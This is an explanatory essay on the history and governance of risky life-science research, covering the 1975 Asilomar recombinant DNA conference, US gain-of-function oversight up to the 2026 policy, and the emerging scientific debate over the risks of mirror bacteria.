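Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. An earlier attempt at self-restraint had gone less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had wanted anyone who received his hybrid viruses to sign an agreement on precautions. NIH adopted the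 idea, but several researchers broke the agreements they had signed. The moratorium was easier to keep because it was short, public and limited to a few experiments. The list was short partly because the committee had chosen one that others were likely to accept.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, roughly 90 of them American, attended the February 1975 conference, along with 16 journalists who agreed not to file stories until it ended. The researchers were excited by what the technique might produce, such as insulin from bacteria, but Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that they were also terrified of creating diseases by accident.

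Most of them knew little about infectious disease. When one working group proposed detailed restrictions, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause one. They admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

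Although nobody had measured the danger in those six months, the scientists had a new way to contain it. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged them to work with bacteria and carriers too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer carrier on paper.

The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) includes the recollections of one of the four nonscientists who took part, whose task was to explain how severely society would punish scientists if an organism escaped and did harm. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described negligence lawsuits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' experiments. The organizers then worked through the night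 on a statement. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes on the last morning, but the participants insisted, and only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final version.

### How the rules matched containment to risk

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principles that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match the strength of that containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They defined four levels of containment.

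| Estimated risk | Examples | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a mist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, inward air flow, weakened bacteria and carriers |
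| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

The classification often rested on plausible guesses. For example, DNA from warm-blooded animals seemed more likely than DNA from frogs or flies to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The statement required stricter containment for DNA from mammals and birds, with particular concern about primates, until researchers knew what a piece of DNA contained.

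Physical barriers keep an organism in the laboratory, while biological barriers, such as the use of a weakened strain, keep it from surviving if it gets out. Suppose one bacterium in a million escapes and one escaped bacterium in a hundred million survives. If the two events are independent, the chance that a given bacterium does both is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻¹⁴. A better biological barrier can make up for weaker physical ones. But if the weakened strain survives a thousand times more often than its designers believed, the combined risk is also a thousand times higher, so Berg and colleagues wanted researchers to test such strains rigorously before relying on them.

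Lewis had made a similar case at the conference as the sole author of a minority report. He argued that work with animal viruses should wait for safer carriers, and the final statement adopted much of his position.

Some experiments were too dangerous for any of the four levels. The statement listed three kinds that researchers should defer: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing any culture of more than ten liters that could make a harmful product.

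### From guidelines to exemptions

NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. In June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines as a condition of its funding, which turned self-restraint into oversight, since officials could now refuse to approve an experiment. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 was a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12. The higher levels required K-12 strains that were, for instance, sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients scarce in nature.

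Within six months the guidelines needed revision. Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time, regretted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists had not consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977 such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it a pathogen. Part of the evidence had been available for more than two years. Anderson and a colleague had told the Asilomar conference that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one working group had made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them.

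Other findings also suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than feared. The foreign DNA was usually less than a thousandth of the amount the bacterium already had. Researchers also discovered that animal genes are interrupted by stretches that do not code for protein. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so they could seldom make a working product from an unmodified animal gene. According to the National Library of Medicine, Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist who had wanted restrictions even tighter than those of 1974, came to regard work with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules.

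NIH issued revised guidelines in December 1978, lowering the containment required for most experiments and exempting the safest kinds. The revision came 18 months after the reassurance at Falmouth, longer than the 13 months biologists had taken to get from Boyer's talk to a moratorium. The first guidelines had no procedure for changing them, and NIH had to get through public hearings and lawsuits. One of the lawsuits was an attempt to stop an experiment designed to measure the risk. The revised guidelines included a way to amend them, which NIH used about every three months.

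### False alarm, precaution or untested risk

For ordinary experiments with K-12, which made up most of the work, the fear was unfounded. If the precautions had been preventing harm, that harm should have begun to appear when NIH relaxed them. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant copies over more than ten years without any demonstrated hazard. The guidelines have loosened much further since, and researchers still widely regard the work as safe.

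The clean safety record does not show whether the experiments that the conference deferred would have been safe on an open bench, because laboratories either avoided dangerous pathogens or handled them only behind air locks.

Some of the precautions were worth having even if recombinant DNA was not dangerous. Before the dispute, many molecular biologists had little training in handling microbes and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection. Grace (2015) found in her case study *The Asilomar Conference* that both Berg and the geneticist George Church counted better laboratory safety among the main results.

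Grace concludes that the specific dangers were almost nonexistent, and that experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known this in 1975. MIRI cautions that nobody independently checked her conclusions. The best argument for worry was that the record of natural microbes might not predict how organisms made in a laboratory would behave. Nature produces few extremely dangerous microbes, but the new technique drew on a narrow set of ingredients, including tumor viruses and gut bacteria, and moved genes between species that were not known to exchange them. Bernard Davis countered that altered organisms should compete poorly with natural ones, and researchers already knew that laboratory mutants were usually weak. Both arguments were reasonable, but neither gave a probability. The harm was not clearly foreseeable by the strict test, but a short pause while somebody consulted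 specialists in infection was a small burden given that uncertainty.

Grace also asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their makers believed. If an organism escaped about once a month, procedures that halved that rate would help greatly if it caused only a mild stomach illness. If its first escape could destroy civilization, the same procedures would delay the disaster by about a month.

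### Weapons and human genetics

The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg and David Baltimore, two of the organizers, later said that the conference's success depended on keeping to scientific questions. Molecular biologists could agree on containment measures such as air locks in four days, but they had no special authority on eugenics or war. One working group nevertheless warned about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

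The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar, and at the closing session their spokesman said that science could remain undivided in a politically divided world. The Soviet government was meanwhile expanding a secret biological weapons program, despite the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and the program later took up genetic engineering. The Asilomar statement would not have hindered it, because containment rules are meant for people who want to avoid releasing a dangerous organism.

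Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and that worry about recombinant weapons probably drew attention away from them. If he is right, the conference's omission of weapons mattered less than it might seem, but the participants had not examined the question and could not have known that.

### The hearings in Cambridge

At Asilomar, scientists who wanted to do the experiments decided how to do them. A group called Science for the People objected to this in an open letter to the conference. The signatories, who included molecular biologists, did not believe their profession could regulate the work wisely on its own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

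Sixteen months later, on the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on plans for recombinant DNA research in the city, home to Harvard and MIT. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him as saying, "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." The city council called for a six-month halt to all work that needed the two highest levels of physical containment and appointed a board of residents to study the matter. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a physician and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They met twice a week through the autumn and heard more than 75 hours of testimony.

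In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with added requirements such as a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council made these recommendations law in February. Talbot describes the result as basically the NIH rules with a few restrictions added, whereas Issues in Science and Technology stresses that Cambridge did not simply adopt them. Both descriptions are fair, because the residents relied on the scientists for how to contain a bacterium but did not trust the universities to check themselves.

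Scientists had feared that laypeople would panic and ban the work, but in Cambridge they did not. The city later became a center of the biotechnology industry. Issues in Science and Technology attributes this to the trust built through public debate, although Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway. It is impossible to tell whether the inspections made anyone safer, because no harm is known to have occurred in places without them either.

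Fredrickson thought a patchwork of local rules was among the most serious threats of the period. Several other towns held their own hearings, and members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied against them, and no bill reached the floor of either house. Outsiders did gain some influence within NIH's system. Its advisory committee had begun with 14 scientists, but after 1978 it had 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include two people from outside the university.

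### What self-restraint depended on

Admirers of Asilomar can point out that scientists raised the alarm before any accident, stopped work they badly wanted to do, and accepted rules that loosened as evidence came in. No government could have acted as quickly. Berg believed this openness about the risks won scientists public trust that they would have lost if someone else had exposed the problem.

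Critics reply that keeping control was part of the purpose. Many participants wanted to avoid legislation, and the lawyers' warnings made them more determined to show that scientists could settle the matter themselves. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose work Grace draws on, suggests that the organizers declined to publish one group's dissent at length because visible disagreement might have invited others to take over. The organizers also edited the statement after the vote. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he might have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

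The ordinary experiments turned out to be safe, so the strict federal regulation that Asilomar kept away would probably have done more harm than good. But nobody at the conference knew they were safe, and a group with so much to gain from continuing would have been badly placed to shut down its own field if the evidence had shown greater danger.

Both sides of this argument also understate how much scientists' self-restraint and outside pressure worked together. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases comparable to the development of AI, including Asilomar and Szilard's campaign. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risk was vivid, the field was small, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported it, and government looked ready to step in. Recombinant DNA met all of these conditions in 1975. The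 astronomer Martin Rees suspects agreement would be harder to reach now, with more researchers, fiercer competition and more commercial pressure. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that others who copied the Asilomar model also copied its faults, and cite the invitation-only conference where the Future of Life Institute drew up its principles for AI.

In 2025, fifty years after the original conference, researchers from Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute convened another on the same grounds, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. One of its five themes was organisms that conventional containment does not suit. Marken observes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 approach equated physical containment with safety. That approach does not help with a crop or microbe intended for release. The participants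 also discussed biological weapons, which the 1975 conference had left out. Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, an advocacy newsletter that campaigns for tighter control of pathogen research, reports broad agreement on red lines around these weapons and around mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules.

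## Influenza gain-of-function research: how dual-use rules developed

The biologists at Asilomar kept weapons off their agenda, and the rules that followed dealt with accidents. Pressure for rules on dual-use research grew after an experiment in Canberra. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues altered the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile, because plagues of mice ruin Australian harvests. The altered virus killed mice of a breed that normally survives mousepox, including many that the researchers had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result raised the fear that somebody could make a smallpox virus that vaccines would not stop.

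The team published its results in 2001, partly as a warning. Later that year two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that earlier research had made the result predictable. They may have been right, but they already knew the outcome, so hindsight bias may have affected their judgment.

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, under the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed that somebody review certain experiments before they began. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven "experiments of concern", those that would:

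- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species it infects;
- help it escape detection;
- help someone turn an organism or toxin into a weapon.

The list named outcomes rather than particular organisms, so it covered the mousepox experiment only if a reviewer foresaw the result. The committee wanted university biosafety committees, which the recombinant DNA rules had created, to review experiments first. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals, and asked for a national board to advise everyone involved. The government set up the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but did not adopt a general policy for reviewing such experiments until 2012.

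### The bird flu papers

By the end of 2011, the World Health Organization had counted nearly 600 human cases of H5N1, a bird flu. More than half of those patients had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily among people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin tried to find out, with funding from NIH. Their work was gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments are those that make a pathogen more dangerous.

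In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made a form of the virus that could spread between mammals through the air. Both groups had finished their experiments and written papers for *Science* and *Nature* before the national board considered whether the results were a security risk. In December the board advised the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never given such advice before and had no power to enforce it.

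The advice proved hard to follow because health agencies in countries with H5N1 had a good claim to the missing details, and American officials found no practical way to share them with those agencies alone. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full. The board met again in March, read revised papers, heard more from the authors, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority had come to think that the viruses were less dangerous than the first drafts implied, and that the details would help health agencies watch for similar changes in wild viruses. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

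Meanwhile, bird flu researchers had voluntarily stopped such experiments. In January 2012 they announced a 60-day halt, but it lasted a year, until just before the government issued the further rules that Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Unlike the mousepox researchers, who were surprised by their result, Fouchier and Kawaoka were deliberately testing whether a dangerous virus could gain a dangerous property. Anyone who read their proposals could have seen the security question, but the funding process did not require anyone to consider it. By late 2011 the results existed and a conference audience had heard some of them, so the board could only decide how widely to spread them. Physicists had reviewed fission papers at the same late stage in 1940, but authors and editors were more willing to cooperate in wartime.

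### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The government issued its first general policy in March 2012, the same week as the board's second vote. Later rules changed which research needed review, who reviewed it and when.

| Rule | What triggers review | Who judges | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 federal policy | Any of seven outcomes in work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | The funding agency | Proposals and existing grants |
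| 2013 H5N1 framework | Proposals expected to make H5N1 that spreads between mammals through the air | The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Before funding |
| 2014 institutional policy | The same outcomes and list as in 2012 | The researcher, then a university committee | Before and during experiments |
| 2017 framework | Work expected to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | A panel in HHS | Before funding |
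| 2024 policy | Risky outcomes with a longer list of agents, or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | The researcher and university, then the funder, with a further federal review for the second group | Before funding and during experiments |
| 2026 policy | Any of seven outcomes with any harmful biological agent, if society could suffer serious harm | The researcher and university, then the funder and one national body | Before application, before funding and during experiments |

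The 2013 framework moved the H5N1 question to the funding stage, when funders could still refuse the money. In 2014, the Obama administration went further and paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. The pause followed a series of accidents at American government laboratories, which Lab Manager reports involved anthrax, bird flu, smallpox and Ebola samples. The 2017 framework ended the pause on condition that a panel in HHS, NIH's parent department, weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. The magazine Reason (2025) reports a long-standing complaint that none of these measures restricted the most dangerous work.

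Officials did not generally apply the guidance to experiments that researchers thought of after their funding had come through (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). This was a weakness because research often takes unexpected turns. It became obvious in October 2022, when Boston University scientists reported on a modified Covid virus. The virus killed 80% of a very sensitive strain of mice, compared with 100% for the original virus in earlier research, but a newspaper headline called it a "new deadly Covid strain". An NIH official said that the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency first.

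The advisory board proposed tighter rules in January 2023, including more openness about government reviews. That October, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (2023) supported merging the overlapping policies into one, to remove contradictions and give researchers fewer rules to learn. The White House merged them in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized federal policy as too lax, gave the new version an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

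The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it, and universities that had spent a year preparing had to start again. The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write a new policy, but they took more than ten months longer. In the meantime NIH cut off money for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign institutions in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended funding for all other dangerous gain-of-function work.

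### What the 2026 policy forbids

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and released by the White House on 28 July, mainly concerns dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may no longer fund anywhere. Its section on research abroad also bars federal money for life-science projects involving foreign countries, institutions or people of concern.

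Research falls in this prohibited class if it seeks, achieves or carries a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and if it could also cause serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or the loss of trade in an important farm product. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes go back to the Fink report. The whole set is almost the same as in the 2012 policy. The first outcome is making an agent more harmful, and a footnote extends it to the creation of mirror organisms.

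The larger change is that the policy no longer uses the list of 15 agents. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food, equipment or natural resources. Mousepox was not on the 2012 list, so the first rules would not have covered the experiment that helped start the discussion.

A project is a potential case if it "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. An agency may fund it only after a national review body has confirmed that it is not in the prohibited class.

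The boundaries of these classes depend on probability. The policy defines "has the potential" to mean that people with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. This is close to the strict test of a foreseeable harm. It also avoids Manson and Sunstein's objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which was that they let a bare possibility of disaster stop research.

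But the policy gives no figure for a non-trivial likelihood or for the "substantial risk" that makes a project forbidden. The second threshold is presumably higher, or there would be no potential cases left to review. The definition of a potential case adds to the uncertainty by using "could potentially result in", a slightly different phrase from the one the policy defines. The day after the policy's release, ASM (2026), the main American society of microbiologists, called the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous.

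### A salmon vaccine under the new rules

Suppose a biologist wants to improve a vaccine for farmed salmon, and one of her planned experiments might enable a salmon virus to evade the existing vaccine. Disrupting a vaccine is one of the seven outcomes. If salmon farming matters enough to the economy, its collapse could count as serious harm to society.

Before a researcher applies for federal money, she has to decide which class her project belongs to. If she aimed to defeat the vaccine, the project would probably be in the prohibited class. She doesn't, but her colleagues estimate a one in fifty chance that the project will defeat it anyway. They would probably call that chance non-trivial, so the project is a potential case. If they had estimated one in ten million, it would be an ordinary project.

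She and a university committee then write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members who know the science and have no conflict of interest. She attests to her conclusion in writing, and a designated university official certifies the application before it goes to the agency.

If the agency is interested, she and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. Besides improving locks and training, the plan must change the experiment wherever necessary to keep it out of the prohibited class, so she replaces the risky step with one that uses only a harmless fragment of the virus. The national review body reads the plan and, if practicable, makes its recommendation within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and they include biologists, doctors, ethicists and specialists in security and law enforcement.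 The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. The agency still makes the final funding decision.

In the second year, some vaccinated salmon unexpectedly fall ill. If her research may now meet the prohibited definition, she must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. This duty applies regardless of what she proposed in her application, which closes the gap that the Boston experiments exposed. However, it cannot undo an unexpected result. Jackson and Ramshaw would also have had to stop, but they would already have had the virus.

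She might also have wrongly attested that her project carried no such risk. The agency is supposed to catch mistakes when it reviews a funding proposal, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of all negative answers each year. A researcher who fails to recognize and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. False certifications could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

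None of the dual-use rules of 2012 to 2017 would have required anyone to review the salmon project, because the virus was not on the list and could not cause a human pandemic.

### Work that stays on a computer

The policy exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

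There is a case for the exemption, because a computer design cannot by itself infect anyone and reviewing every biological computer model would bring in a great deal of harmless research. But the policy's definition of serious harm to society includes information hazards, which are risks from the spread of true information, and a design for a dangerous virus might be one. The exemption matters more as the software improves. In RAND's October 2026 podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, the host describes an experiment earlier that year in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

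Review at the proposal stage covers such a design only if the person proposing to make it wants federal money or works somewhere that receives it. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must look for dangerous research funded by others and report it each year. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require legislation.

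### Waiting for the guidance

The policy could not operate until the agencies explained how to apply it. Counting from 20 July, they had until 18 October to create the national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. Another passage, however, allows 180 days for the guidance, or until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the November deadline and keeps projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. The agencies appear to have announced neither by early December 2026. If so, some projects had by then been on hold for nearly a year and a half, including any that the new rules would allow.

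In August, NIH also published a draft policy on work with biohazards that would replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of the Asilomar conference. It took public comments until 19 October.

### Whether preparedness will suffer

Critics fear that the policy will stop research that protects people. Scientists alter pathogens to learn how they might evolve and to design vaccines, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that shutting down such broadly defined categories of work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research "to detect, prevent, and treat illness". In Infection Control Today's *Can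 We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

The experiments that officials did not review in 2022 are a partial answer to Doran. The worry about breadth has better support. In July 2025 ASM (2025) and 39 other organizations complained that the executive order had led to dozens of grants being suspended, some for research long regarded as essential to public health. Many of these groups represent the people who lost the grants, but the research they defend varies greatly in risk. Think Global Health describes a review of about 7,000 papers in which scientists had added or removed properties of organisms, ranging from harmless bacteria used to make drugs to avian flu and MERS.

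Supporters reply that the ban is narrower than critics suggest. It does not prohibit the development of essential vaccines and treatments, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to them against its dangers, and in a declared emergency the national body can decide within 30 days. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in his announcement of the policy that dangerous gain-of-function research "can significantly endanger American lives". According to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis, many critics of such research fear that experiments meant to prepare for a pandemic could accidentally start one. Since a pandemic could kill millions, while losing a research project delays knowledge, a ban can be justified even if the chance of an accident is small. That argument is strong for an experiment like Fouchier's, but it does not justify delaying one in which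 experts see no plausible route to serious harm.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which research officials will restrict, and that has become harder to predict now that the rules depend on an experiment's possible consequences instead of a list. Researchers can check a list quickly, but it contains only the pathogens that somebody already fears. Wain-Hobson welcomes the new approach because no list can cover everything that biology might produce. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises "a single, clear standard" in place of subjective ones, which is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on what experts would call non-trivial. Researchers also make the first judgment about their own work, as they did at Asilomar.

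*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the possible ways of applying the policy range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He wants strict controls, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the vagueness. The national body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, which will make it easier to tell whether the policy is being applied too loosely or too strictly. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the advisory board, says in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do gain-of-function research of concern. If the reports list hundreds of projects a year, most will probably be ones that nobody had worried about before.

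## Mirror bacteria: rules for an organism that does not exist

The American policy of July 2026 has a footnote on mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their flu viruses when a board first considered the danger. Nobody is likely to be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, but scientists are already arguing about where the research should stop. The research is still easy to control, but the best evidence about the danger would come from the organism itself.

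### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that have the same parts but are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. Nobody knows why life uses almost entirely one form of each molecule.

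In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. Mirror molecules fit one another just as ordinary ones do, so the bacterium should work as well as the one it copied. But it would interact differently with other living things, because their molecules recognize each other largely by shape. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, gives the example of mirror glucose, which tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories because our enzymes cannot break it down. Much of the dispute about mirror bacteria is over which of the body's defenses would respond to reversed molecules, as the tongue does, and which would fail, as the enzymes do.

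In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them. If it could not detect or destroy mirror bacteria, they might multiply until the host died. They would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so people, livestock and crops might all be vulnerable. In soil and water, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. They could then persist there and repeatedly infect new hosts.

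### From a grant to a warning

Two chemists at Purdue University raised the possible danger of mirror organisms as early as 1992, after a team had made the first mirror-image protein. They wrote to *Science* that such organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), they also urged future makers of synthetic life to consider this in detail before starting. Few biologists pursued the idea, because a mirror cell seemed so remote.

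In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia to propose daring projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes (2026) reports that mirror bacteria were a favorite. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, recalled that everybody thought the idea was "cool". NSF awarded $4 million to a team of five researchers, and the award record describes a hoped-for ability to "safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (National Science Foundation, 2019). Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

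The grant came with a bioethics panel, to be led by the sociologist John Evans, according to Dillon in *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*. Evans and two of the five researchers, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also formed a discussion group with a philosopher and a bioethicist, which met about four times a year. By 2024 the group had not specifically considered whether anyone should make mirror bacteria, as Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) recalled in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*. The 2019 workshop had not included an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease, and such expertise had also been scarce at Asilomar.

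The warning about mirror bacteria began outside the grant system. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charity that had been studying catastrophic biological risks, started funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whose research for the charity included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By early 2024 a growing group was presenting the danger to specialists as a hypothesis and asking them to refute it.

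The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. Then he realized that several of the steps that lead to antibody production depend on handed receptors. Glass said he began to feel ill as he saw where 20 years of his work might lead.

Both were among the 38 people who signed the *Science* article, as were four of the five researchers on the NSF grant. They were arguing against their own former ambitions, which makes them more credible. But the group grew around people who found the argument persuasive. Some of them set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps to fund it. Tests by people outside this circle would therefore be especially valuable.

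### What experiments support

The best-supported claim is that mirror bacteria would resist natural phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, calls this "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). This is still an inference from well-established chemistry, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test.

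Experiments support the claim that mirror bacteria could find food. Some common bacteria grow well in the laboratory on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions should do the same. It is harder to say whether they could compete in the wild, because much of the food there has the wrong handedness for them. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, thinks they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage", according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at using many nutrients, but think that freedom from predators might make up for it.

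The claims about immunity rest partly on experiments with single molecules. Mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they do not reliably provoke antibodies. Researchers infer from these results how an animal would respond to a whole mirror bacterium. Relman supports the inference with the example of children born with faults in immune detection, who die in early childhood even with treatment, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. If losing one pathway can kill, losing several at once should be worse. The comparison is imperfect because some of the microbes that infect these children have evolved to live in people, whereas a mirror bacterium would have no such adaptations unless someone engineered them.

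Some defenses depend less on handedness. American Association of Immunologists' *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research* (2025) mentions one branch of complement, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes, and some of the short proteins the body uses to kill bacteria. Slides that the National Academies published from a workshop in September 2025 describe an experiment with gels that contained mirror peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The gels caused no immediate inflammation but did lead to a strong response that depended on T cells, a type of immune cell. This counts against the idea that the immune system cannot detect mirror molecules. A slow response could still come too late, because a bacterium that divides every two hours increases about 4,000-fold in a day.

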